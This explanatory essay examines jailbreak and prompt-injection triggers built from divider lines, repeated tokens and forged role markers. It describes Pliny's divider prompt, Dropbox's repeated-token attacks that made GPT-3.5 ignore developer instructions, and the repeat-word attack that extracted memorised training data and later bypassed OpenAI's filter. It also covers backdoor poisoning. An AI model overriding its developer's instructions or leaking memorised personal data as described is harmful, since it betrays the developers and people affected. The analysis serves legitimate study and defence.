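# Jailbreak triggers made of dashes, separators and role markers, and what patching them fixes

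## How a chat model reads separators and roles

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations and refuse certain requests. It sometimes answers a request it would otherwise refuse when the prompt contains a row of dashes, a long run of one repeated token, or text that imitates the markers separating one speaker from another. A specific sequence of characters reputed to have this effect is called a trigger string. A patch is any change a provider makes to stop a known trigger, whether in a filter, a classifier, the program that prepares the text, or the model itself. How much a patch fixes depends on what the trigger was acting on, so this section starts with what a model receives when someone types a line of dashes.

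### From characters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. A token may be a word, part of a word or a run of punctuation. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* (tiktoken is the company's open-source tokenizer library), the sentence "tiktoken is great!" becomes six numbers, the last of which stands for the exclamation mark. Each number selects one row in a large table of learned values, and the model computes with that row. The table in Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256 rows of 4,096 values each, according to Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. A model can learn facts about the characters in a token, but it does not receive the characters themselves.

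Most current models get their vocabulary, the list of tokens they use, from a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample text, gives that pair a new number, replaces it everywhere, and repeats. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through a toy example by hand, in which three rounds shorten a string of 11 letters to 5 tokens while the vocabulary grows from four entries to seven. A real corpus takes tens of thousands of rounds, and strings that were common in the sample text end up encoded in few tokens.

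Rows of dashes were very common, because programmers and writers of plain text files use them as dividers. *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer* (Yesilyurt, 2026) lists the longest entries in o200k_base, the published vocabulary behind GPT-4o and GPT-5. In that vocabulary, a row of 96 dashes is a single token (number 85810), and so is a row of 112. The 96 dashes plus one space form a separate token (number 141084), with its own row in the table of learned values. The older vocabulary behind GPT-4 also has a single token for 96 dashes. If a row's length has no entry, the tokenizer splits it into a few shorter pieces.

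A run of repeated characters can be a single token, so the model receives one number for the 96 identical characters that a reader sees. The same is true of spaces. *Batching BPE Tokenization Merges* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's vocabulary has a separate token for each run length from 1 to 79 spaces.

Other tokenizers treat the same row differently. Before merging starts, a tokenizer cuts the text at fixed boundaries that no token can cross. OpenAI's cutting rule keeps a run of punctuation in one piece, so the dashes can merge. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenizers, includes a design that isolates each punctuation character. Under that design, 96 dashes stay 96 tokens, all with the same number. A claim about what a row of dashes does to a model is therefore incomplete unless it names the tokenizer. Even an exact token count describes only the form of the input, and, as Yesilyurt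 also warns, nobody can infer a model's behaviour from its vocabulary.

### A conversation as one stream

A chat window shows messages in separate boxes, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. All models of this kind, chat-trained or not, only continue such a sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, calls this the critical insight for understanding them. The chat template is the fixed format that turns a list of messages into that sequence and labels the source of each message with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). Hugging Face's course on agents adds that the software rejoins the whole conversation at every turn. With the third question, the model receives the first two again, together with its own earlier answers, as one stand-alone text.

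OpenAI has published a full worked example, about the weather in San Francisco, for harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. The stream opens with token 200006, which marks the start of a message. Next come the label "system" and token 200008, which separates the label from the content. The content gives the model's name, the current date and how much effort to spend on reasoning, and token 200007 then ends the message. The second message has the same structure and carries the application developer's instructions, here a request for a friendly tone and a description of some weather functions. OpenAI gives these instructions the separate role "developer", though they are what most people mean by a system prompt. The third message contains the user's question.

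At this point the model writes some reasoning and a request to call one of the functions. It can't run the function itself, so the application runs it and pastes the result (sunny, 20 degrees) into the stream as another message, with the function's name in place of the role. The application then adds an opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

The tool result comes from outside and could be a web page or a stranger's email, but it enters the same stream as the developer's instructions. When messages conflict, OpenAI ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. The format labels the messages but has no mechanism to enforce this ranking. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that language models work on linear sequences of tokens and have no built-in special handling of roles. If a model gives a system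 message priority over a web page, it learned to do so in training.

The labels still strongly affect the result. Hugging Face notes that if the application leaves off the marker that opens the model's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Developers also have to use the right markers for each model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but their templates use different markers, and both would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

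### Four things that look alike on screen

The numbers 200006, 200007 and 200008 are reserved tokens, which many writers call special or control tokens. Roitman defines them as vocabulary entries that carry structure rather than language. Karpathy and Turgutlu explain that they bypass byte-pair encoding and have numbers outside the regular vocabulary, so merging ordinary text never produces one. A reserved token enters the stream when the template inserts it, or when the tokenizer finds the matching characters in a text and is allowed to convert them. In tiktoken a setting controls this conversion, and the library can raise an error when a text contains a marker that the setting forbids. In other libraries the characters may pass through unnoticed. Karpathy and Turgutlu open with several puzzles, including why a model abruptly halts when its input contains the written form of the end-of-text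 marker.

Reserved tokens are also sparse. OpenAI shows a short model response, with a line of reasoning and the answer to 2 + 2, as 36 token numbers, seven of which are reserved. The word "assistant" is an ordinary token, number 173781, which the same word can have in a novel. It becomes a role label only because of the reserved tokens around it.

That leaves four kinds of formatting that are easy to mix up.

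| On screen | What the model receives | How it gets there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A row of dashes or similar characters (a separator) | One ordinary token or a few with many tokenizers; one per character with some | Anyone can type it |
| A long run of one repeated token | The same number again and again | Anyone can type it |
| A genuine reserved token | One number from the reserved range | The chat template inserts it, or the tokenizer converts matching text |
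| A look-alike marker | Several ordinary tokens that together resemble a reserved one | Anyone can type it |

People confuse separators with repeated tokens because both look like repetition, and the only way to tell which one a given line is is to check how it is tokenized. Role markers are even harder to tell apart, since a real reserved token and a plain-text look-alike may match character for character in a chat log and differ only in their token IDs. A patch aimed at one can therefore miss the other completely. The look-alike can still cause harm, because a model may treat the text after it as coming from a role other than its true one, an error known as role confusion.

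### Refusal as a learned tendency

Developers train a model in stages to make it refuse harmful requests. Pre-training on a huge body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, including a harmful request. The developer then trains it on conversations in the chat template, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Usually there is another stage, in which the model writes several answers and training rewards those that human raters or a grading model prefer; for a dangerous request, the refusal should score best. Each step in these later stages slightly adjusts the model's weights, its learned numerical settings, so that the opening words of a refusal become more probable after such a request. When the model is in use, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule selects one. No line of code in this process checks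 the request and blocks the answer, though a provider can add a separate filter that does. The probability that the model itself refuses depends on all the tokens in the stream, including those that only make up a divider.

The gpt-oss models write their reasoning and their final answer in separate labelled channels. In its guide, OpenAI warns developers against showing users the reasoning, because the company did not train it to the same safety standards. The same weights can therefore behave more or less safely depending on which label precedes the text. Habits learned from examples could easily vary with the label in this way, unlike a hard-coded ban.

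A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it came from someone entitled to give it instructions. Jailbreaks are usually written by the user, but an injection may come from someone who never opens the chat and instead plants a sentence in a web page that a tool later fetches. The injected instruction may be innocent in itself, such as a request to forward a message, and is a problem because the person giving it has no authority to do so.

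The two overlap when someone uses false authority to get forbidden content. A user who forges a system message to stop the model from refusing does both, and so does someone who plants a document asking for something the model should refuse to anyone. Forged role markers fit both categories more readily than rows of dashes do, because a marker indicates who is supposedly speaking.

Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends on what counts as success, who or what judges it, and how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% chance per try, the chance over 20 tries is about 64%. Real tries are seldom independent, so this is only a rough guide, but an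 attacker who keeps trying can still have a good chance of success even when the rate per attempt is low.

### Willison's argument about delimiters

The software developer Simon Willison gave an early account of the underlying problem in May 2023, in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*. He was responding to an online prompting course by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng, made in partnership with OpenAI, which recommended delimiters as a defence against prompt injection. The developer puts the user's text between rows of backticks and tells the model to summarise whatever lies between them. The model is then supposed to treat any instructions inside as text to summarise. Willison (2023) reported that the course's own example appeared to work, but he then broke the scheme in two ways.

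The obvious attack was to type the delimiter inside the user's text, so that the quoted part seemed to end early and the rest read as a new instruction. Willison conceded that a developer could guard against this by stripping delimiters from the input or generating random ones that an attacker can't guess. His other attack used no delimiter. The text made it look as though the summary had already been written, then asked for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote.

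He explained that the model's input is a list of integers, and that any difference between instructions and user input is "flattened down to that sequence of integers". The model produces a likely continuation of the whole list. A delimiter adds more integers to the list, which may make one continuation more likely than another but can't guarantee any particular continuation.

I find this convincing for delimiters made of ordinary text, but somewhat overstated as a claim about the sequence itself. Reserved tokens are integers too, and a strict enough tokenizer can stop users from typing them, so the sequence can contain a boundary that an attacker can't forge. But the tokenizer can't make the model give that boundary its proper weight. Willison's panda poem worked without a forged boundary, using only a plausible story about what had already happened, and training is the only protection inside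 the model against that. Willison didn't measure how good that protection was. His evidence is a few single runs in OpenAI's playground, which show that delimiters can fail but not how often.

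## Divider lines in jailbreak prompts

The best-known separators in jailbreak prompts come from Pliny the Liberator, also called Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous red-teamer (someone who attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses). Many of the prompts Pliny publishes contain a decorative line of dashes, slashes or similar symbols with single letters between them. The letters can spell a phrase that includes Pliny's name, so the line also serves as a signature. Its fame has encouraged the idea that the line itself weakens a model's refusals.

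### Pliny's divider

VentureBeat (2024) described a typical case in an interview with Pliny. OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m., Pliny posted a short text prompt on X that got past GPT-4o's restrictions. Until OpenAI patched the prompt, anyone could paste it into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. Pliny had already broken the restrictions on Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi.

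The GPT-4o prompt required the model to begin its reply with a conventional refusal, then write the divider, then give the answer the user wanted. The divider therefore appears twice, once in the user's instructions and once in the model's reply. Explanations of why the divider works mostly concern the copy in the reply, because the forbidden content comes straight after it.

GPT-4o's tokenizer stores a plain row of 96 dashes as one token. In a line like this, letters interrupt the punctuation, so the tokenizer splits the line into many ordinary tokens, in a sequence that few other texts contain.

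Besides the divider, the prompt had labelled fields and demanded a defiant tone, a minimum length and disguised spelling. Other jailbreak prompts also ask the model to play a persona without restrictions. Any of these features could weaken refusal without the divider. Disguised spelling, for example, may get past a filter that looks for certain words, and a minimum length rules out a one-sentence refusal. The success of the whole prompt therefore doesn't show which feature was responsible.

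Pliny told VentureBeat that prompts people report as no longer working usually work again after a few retries or small changes of wording. A single success with the divider and a single failure without it therefore don't show that the divider matters, because the difference could be due to chance.

### The boundary hypothesis

The argument that a divider line helps a jailbreak work has three premises, each supported by less evidence than the one before it: the model processes the line as a boundary, it treats the text after it as a new segment, and it is less inclined to refuse in that segment.

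**The model processes the line as a boundary.** The best support comes from research on making models more efficient. When a language model processes a token, it draws information from earlier tokens, weighting each by an attention score. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined these scores while Llama-3-8B-Instruct processed a maths word problem. Commas and full stops scored higher than the nouns and verbs around them. The paper proposes that the model stores a summary of each stretch of text in the separator that ends it.

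To test this, the researchers cut off the model's access to most earlier tokens, without retraining it. It could still use the first three tokens, the most recent 256 and all the separators in between. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 77.2%, compared with 77.8% with full access. When the researchers removed the older separators as well, the score fell to 69.7%. Having fewer tokens could explain part of that fall, so they extended the recent stretch to 380 tokens to make up the number, but the score rose only to 70.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction. The model also did significantly worse when the researchers kept tokens at regular intervals instead of the separators, so it does seem to matter that the tokens sit at natural breaks.

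This is good evidence that ordinary punctuation carries information about the text before it. But Chen and colleagues tested only common punctuation and whitespace, such as line breaks, not decorative lines. A model has probably also learned that a row of dashes marks a break, but we can only guess whether it has learned this about a line of mixed letters and symbols.

Another finding about delimiters supports the premise less. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer, are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was about 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. These massive activations appeared at the first token of the input and at the first full stop or line break, and in later layers most of the attention went to those two places.

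The numbers that models store at delimiters are nearly constant, so they carry almost no information about the particular text, even though they look like a boundary signal. The model still needs them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead fixed the numbers at their average values, whatever the input, accuracy was 68.94%. They suggest that models store the constants at delimiters because those tokens carry little meaning that could be lost.

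The positions of massive activations don't fit the premise well either. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they occur at the first full stop or line break, which will usually come before a divider halfway through a conversation. Mistral-7B and several other models have them at more delimiters, but also at words such as "and" or "of", which don't normally mark boundaries.

Even these positions can depend on the set-up. Input to most models is supposed to start with a reserved beginning-of-sequence token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that Sun and colleagues left this token out by default, although they checked three models with it and still found massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B, the first delimiter loses its massive activation when the input starts with this token. Results from bare text may therefore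 not carry over to a chat window.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single number determines whether a token develops massive activations. The number sits at a fixed position in the input to one part of the network, and the position differs from model to model. With an open-weight model, a researcher could check a divider directly by reading this number for each of its tokens. Finding that a divider triggers massive activations would still reveal little about refusal, because the activations are close to constant.

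The separator experiments are about what a model carries forward from the text before a break. They don't show that the model treats what follows as a new segment and starts afresh, and they give some reason to expect the opposite. If a separator stores a summary of the preceding segment, the request and the refusal remain available to the model after the divider.

Models may still have learned that the topic or tone often changes after a line of dashes. That is plausible, given how people use such lines, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues measured it. Pliny's prompt would be a poor test because it explicitly asked for a different kind of answer after the line, so a model that changed its tone there could have been following instructions.

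The most important premise, that refusal is weaker in the new segment, has the least evidence. The separator and activation experiments measured how well models predict text and answer ordinary test questions, and none involved a harmful request.

There is a plausible mechanism, though. In Pliny's format, the model writes the opening words of a refusal, which its training already makes likely, and then has to continue. Training conversations probably contain few refusals followed by a divider and a second answer, so training may have little effect on what the model writes next.

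But this mechanism depends on the model refusing first and then continuing its reply. A blank line or a plain heading might work as well as an elaborate divider. If so, the jailbreak works because of the order of the reply, and the symbols only mark where the refusal ends.

### Did the string gain force from training data?

Another theory is that the divider works because models have seen it before. In the episode notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 podcast interview with Pliny, the hosts write that the "Pliny divider" is now embedded so deeply in model weights that it turns up unprompted in WhatsApp messages. The notes include no examples or counts. If the story is accurate, it shows that a model can reproduce the divider, but a model can memorise a string without becoming any more compliant when a user types it.

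Pliny's prompt worked within hours of GPT-4o's release, so the model can't have learned from that post or from anything written about it, though its training data may have included earlier prompts with similar lines. Training on such prompts could have strengthened the effect in later models, but it can't explain how the first ones worked.

Someone can deliberately make a string trigger a behaviour in a model by planting it in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into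 the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers judged success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

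This result is weaker support for the training-data theory than it appears, even though a widely shared jailbreak prompt could plausibly appear on 250 web pages. Gibberish followed the trigger in every poisoned document, whereas what follows Pliny's divider varies from page to page. Some pages show a successful jailbreak, while others, such as VentureBeat's article, quote the prompt and then discuss it. A developer who trained the model to refuse known jailbreak prompts would even teach it to associate the divider with refusal.

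Souly and colleagues also studied a different behaviour, gibberish output, because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas compliance with harmful requests often becomes measurable only after further training. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

The same study did produce a trigger for compliance, but by a more direct method. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained for chat, and trained it further on harmful questions, paired with harmful answers if they included the trigger and refusals if they didn't. The model learned to comply when the trigger was present and mostly refused otherwise, even when given a similar-looking trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the harmless examples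 from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's training service for customers.

So a string can come to trigger compliance if an attacker controls some of the examples used in this later training. Ordinary web posts usually enter earlier, during pre-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted at that stage survives realistic refusal training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, they trained a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. Their results make the training-data theory possible but provide no evidence that Pliny's divider works this way.

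### An ablation that would settle it

An ablation experiment removes or replaces one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed. Here the experimenter would change only the divider and keep the request, persona, format demands and spelling the same. Trying different replacements would also help distinguish the competing explanations.

According to the notes to Latent Space, Pliny's prompts also introduce "steered chaos" that pulls a model out of distribution, towards inputs unlike those in its training. On this account, the divider line works because it is strange, and it doesn't need to mark a boundary.

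| Change to the prompt | If the boundary matters | If strangeness matters | If the model learned this exact string | If other ingredients do the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the divider | Success falls | Success falls | Success falls | Little change |
| Put a plain, conventional divider in its place | Little change | Success falls | Success falls | Little change |
| Put an equally odd but new line in its place | Little change, if the model still processes it as a break | Little change | Success falls | Little change |
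| Move the original line away from the break | Success falls | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The predictions are idealised, and several causes could operate together. The line might help only when the prompt also tells the model to refuse first. Testing this requires four success rates: *A* with both the line and the refuse-first instruction, *B* with only the instruction, *C* with only the line, and *D* with neither. *A* − *B* is the line's effect with the instruction, and *C* − *D* is its effect without it. If *A* − *B* is large and *C* − *D* is near zero, the line's effect depends on the instruction.

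The test would also need many attempts. Suppose the prompt succeeds in 40% of 200 tries with the divider and 30% of 200 without it. Even if all the tries are independent, the 95% margin of error on that ten-point difference is about nine points, so the true effect could be from about 1 point to 19. The experimenter should also use many different requests and a judge who doesn't know which version produced each reply. The judge should count only replies that contain the forbidden content, since a model can write the refusal, the divider and then something harmless.

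VentureBeat and Latent Space report no comparison of this kind, so their accounts support the claim that some of Pliny's complete prompts worked but don't show how much the divider contributed. Repeating the May 2024 prompt in ChatGPT wouldn't show this either, because OpenAI has since patched it and a failure could come from the patch. An open-weight model would be a better subject, because its weights stay the same throughout the experiment and no outside filter affects the result.

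## Long runs of a repeated token

The evidence on divider lines comes from complete prompts, where the line is only one of several parts. Researchers have tested long runs of a repeated token much more directly, in prompts that contain little else, and have traced the effect to individual neurons in open-weight models. The patches are also easier to date, because engineers at Dropbox kept testing OpenAI's models as the filters changed.

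### How GPT-3.5 came to ignore its instructions

Dropbox used OpenAI's models in its products. While reviewing their security in April 2023, its engineers noticed that GPT-3.5 could ignore its instructions when a user's text contained a long repeated sequence of characters. They published their experiments that July in *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023).

In one experiment, the engineers put control characters, non-printing codes that make a terminal do things like move its cursor, between two unrelated questions. GPT-3.5 answered both questions when a single control character separated them, but only the second when a long run did. Some of these characters move the cursor back over existing text, so the engineers first suspected that the model was treating the first question as overwritten. Their next results didn't fit that idea, because one character that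 should move back over text had no effect even when it filled almost the whole prompt. A written-out code for the same character, which is ordinary text, made the model skip the first question.

Another experiment imitated a business application. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to answer only from a supplied text, to give a set reply if the answer wasn't there, and to follow no further instructions. The supplied text was one short sentence. The engineers then asked six questions, repeating each one with longer runs in front of it. When they asked for the name of a 1982 film, which the supplied text didn't mention, the model at first gave the set reply. With a longer run, it named the film. With the longest runs, some answers had nothing to do with the question. For example, when asked for the first 100 words of its prompt, GPT-3.5 recited the first 100 digits of π.

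This is prompt injection as defined earlier, because a user's text overrode the developer's instructions without any forged marker. Breitenbach and colleagues ran the model at its least random setting and showed one answer per length, so their results establish a trend but not a failure rate. The version of GPT-4 with a context window (the amount of text it can process at once) of about 8,000 tokens resisted. The version with a window of about 32,000 tokens showed similar effects, but only with much longer runs.

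Breitenbach and Wood (2024) report in *Bye Bye Bye* that by October 2023 the Dropbox team had found that runs of ordinary English words had the same effect as control characters, which pointed to repeated tokens as the cause. One noun they used is a single token when a space precedes it and three tokens when it doesn't, so two lines can look nearly identical on screen while only one repeats a single token.

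### Memorised text from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, while working on attacks for an unrelated paper, Google DeepMind researcher Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely when asked to keep repeating a word. On 31 July he and his colleagues found that long passages of its output also appeared in The Pile, a public collection of training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) published the full study in November as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*.

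OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so to recognise memorised text, the researchers combined four large public collections into nine terabytes of text and searched for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose 50 by checking how much recent news articles overlapped by chance with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure to be safe.

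The team gave several models random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and counted the share of output tokens that fell inside a memorised passage. By this measure, ChatGPT at first seemed to leak almost nothing. The share was 0.02% for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model they tested, and 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI hadn't tuned for conversation. Either the chat model had memorised far less, or its chat training made it less likely to output what it had memorised.

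The repetition attack showed that the chat training was hiding the model's memorisation. When the team asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a single word forever, it did so for a while and then diverged, meaning it dropped the task and wrote unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some matched the public text collections word for word. For about $200 in fees, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), raised the count to 27,171 for the same sum. The passages included poems, program code, website terms of service and real people's contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

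These counts are probably too low, since the nine terabytes don't include all of OpenAI's training data. The team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found matches for 150, whereas the public collections had matches for only 70.

The researchers took 1,000 of the longest passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had produced after a repeated word and gave the model the beginning of each. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, so an ordinary test like this one would have missed nearly all of the passages.

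### How this differs from answering a harmful request

Attackers typically use a jailbreak to get a particular forbidden answer. Here the attacker asks only for repetition, and the model stops behaving like a chat assistant and continues text roughly as a base model would. The attacker has little control over the output and can influence its theme but can't get a specific question answered. Nasr and colleagues found that words related to literature tended to produce passages from novels and poems, and that sexual words tended to produce explicit text.

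The two kinds of failure overlap. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests connected with extracting training data, so leaking such data can defeat a safeguard. An automatic rating tool also gave 133 of the leaked outputs a toxicity score above 50%, but this was text the model happened to have memorised. Nasr, Rando and colleagues contrast their work with earlier attacks that made models produce harmful content.

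Dropbox's experiments come closer to a jailbreak, since GPT-3.5 answered questions that the developer had told it not to answer. But the questions were harmless, and the restriction came from an instruction in the prompt. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests during training, and those refusals may be harder to disrupt than an instruction a few hundred tokens earlier in the prompt. Neither group's results therefore establish that a long run weakens refusals.

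### OpenAI's two filters

Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published it on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. At least part of the patch was in place by then. When 404 Media tried the attack for its article *Google Researchers' Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused the request.

The patch didn't work the same way everywhere. For The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter tried a similar request through three services. GPT-4 blocked it. GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own service repeated the word endlessly without leaking anything. GPT-3.5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud still switched to random text, which the reporter couldn't trace to training data. One person's informal trials suggest that a patch on one company's servers may not protect customers who use the same model through another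 company.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that ChatGPT diverged only when asked to repeat a word stored as a single token. When they asked for a word made of several tokens, the model either kept repeating it or declined. OpenAI's first filter matched this emphasis, rejecting prompts that contained enough repetitions of a single token. Breitenbach and Wood recorded it doing so on 4 January 2024. They date the filter to around the paper's publication in one place and to shortly after it in another.

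On 8 January, Breitenbach and Wood tested a sequence of two tokens they had found by chance. When the sequence was repeated many times in the prompt, it passed the filter and made GPT-3.5 write text from a software tool's documentation. A day later, another two-token sequence made GPT-4 write a passage from the Book of Genesis.

Their result conflicts with the 2023 paper less than it seems to, because Nasr and colleagues asked the model to write the repetitions itself, while these prompts already contained them. When Breitenbach and Wood asked GPT-4 to keep writing a two-token phrase, it did so for ten minutes without diverging, and then the connection timed out. A rule about when a model diverges while writing repetitions apparently did not predict well which repetitions in a prompt were dangerous.

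The evidence of memorisation also meets a less strict standard than in the 2023 paper. The GPT-3.5 output matched the documentation in four stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. None reaches the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues required, though two are well above the 25 they had seen match by chance. The Genesis passage closely followed a particular English translation, which is good evidence of memorisation, but it exposed nothing private, and GPT-4 didn't produce it every time.

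Dropbox reported both findings to OpenAI on 24 January 2024. OpenAI asked for 90 days to investigate and soon confirmed that both were data-extraction vulnerabilities. When Breitenbach and Wood tried again on 29 January, the filter also blocked repeated multi-token sequences.

They had also warned that a very short request for endless repetition could occupy OpenAI's servers for a long time. OpenAI didn't confirm this as a bug, but by the same date it had introduced a time limit that ended such requests with an error message. The limit doesn't depend on recognising a sequence, so it saves computing time whatever the model is repeating.

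Even the wider filter left the memorised text inside the model. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post published with the 2023 paper, distinguishes an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. A web firewall can block a known malicious command, but the database behind it may still accept others. In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was repetition, and the vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised training data and could diverge from its chat behaviour. Filtering repetition, or training the model to refuse to repeat words forever, addresses only the exploit.

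Nasr, Rando and colleagues then recovered memorised text from gpt-3.5-turbo without using repetition. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model further on 1,000 passages from the earlier attack, which cost about $3. When given random snippets, the fine-tuned model produced output in which 16.9% of tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.08% before. They counted only passages that weren't in the new training examples, so the model must have learned them earlier. An attacker needs access to a fine-tuning service, so this method can't always replace a prompt, but it shows that blocking the repeated word had not removed the memorised data.

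### Attention sinks

The 2023 paper offered a tentative explanation for the divergence. During pre-training, developers often join many documents into one long sequence, with a reserved token at each join. The model learns to disregard everything before that token, because the next document is usually unrelated. OpenAI prevents users from inserting the token, but a long repetition might have a similar effect. The researchers found that as a word was repeated in LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model, one of the vectors used to compute attention became more and more like the vector for the beginning-of-sequence token, but they didn't know why.

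*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that starts with attention sinks. A model has many attention heads, which work in parallel to collect information from the text. At each position, a head divides its attention among the current token and the earlier ones, and the shares must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. In trained models, much of the surplus goes to the first token, which acts as a sink by absorbing attention while adding little to the result. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues found at the first token are part of the same phenomenon.

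To create a sink there, the model has to tell which token is first. Yona and colleagues worked out how this happens in LLaMA-2, and why a long run interferes with it:

1. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The heads in LLaMA-2's first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others available, so all its attention goes to itself. This gives it a distinctive result, which serves as a mark.
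2. In a slightly later layer, a neuron responds to the mark by adding very large values to the token's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model holds for each token as it works.
3. The large hidden state attracts attention in the layers that follow, so the first token becomes a sink.
4. Late in a long run, almost all the other tokens a head can attend to are copies of the current one. Collecting information from the copies gives nearly the same result as attending only to itself, so the first layer marks these tokens as well.
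5. The neuron then amplifies the repeated tokens, and later layers give them far too much attention. The model departs from the task.

The researchers supported the middle of this chain with an intervention. As a run grew longer, the hidden states of the repeated tokens approached the size of the first token's. Setting the output of the suspected neurons to zero shrank the hidden states of both the repeated tokens and the beginning-of-sequence token, which is strong evidence that the same neurons produce the large hidden states in both cases. The researchers also found one neuron whose value perfectly separated first tokens from all others in their sample.

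Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why false sinks lead to memorised text. In their main example, Pythia-12B, a model with public training data, wrote about 3D printing after a repeated word. The text resembled a web page in the training data, but only as a paraphrase, and would not have counted as memorised under the 2023 paper's rule.

### Why the run comes to resemble a single token

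The fourth step depends on the text before the run having less and less influence. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that *k* prefix tokens come before *n* copies of a repeated token, and that a head gives every token an equal attention score. The prefix then gets this share of the attention:

share = *k* / (*k* + *n*)

With 20 prefix tokens and 20 copies, the prefix gets 50% of the attention. With 500 copies, it gets 3.8%. These figures assume equal weights, but real heads give some tokens much higher scores than others. If each of *k* prefix tokens has *w* times the weight of each of *n* copies, the prefix's share is *kw* / (*kw* + *n*). For the 20 prefix tokens to keep half the attention against 500 copies, *w* would have to be 25. A head can compensate for a long run by weighting the instructions heavily, but a long enough run will outweigh any fixed weight.

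Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let *h*(*n*) be the model's internal representation of the last token after *k* fixed prefix tokens and *n* copies of some token. Let *h*₀ be the representation of that token when it is the entire input. The theorem states that:

‖*h*(*n*) − *h*₀‖ → 0 as *n* → ∞

The vertical bars denote the distance between the two representations. In a long enough run, the model's representation of the last copy becomes indistinguishable from its representation of the same token alone at the start of a text.

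In a single layer, attention produces a weighted average of vectors, one for each token. All the copies contribute the same vector, because in these models a token's position affects how much attention it gets but not what it contributes. Only the prefix can therefore make the average differ from that of a lone token. If the prefix has total weight *a* and no vector is longer than *r*, the difference is at most 2*ra*. Attention scores are bounded, so each of the *k* prefix tokens has weight at most *c*/*n* for some constant *c*, and *a* is at most *kc*/*n*. So the difference is at most 2*rkc*/*n*, and doubling the run halves this bound.

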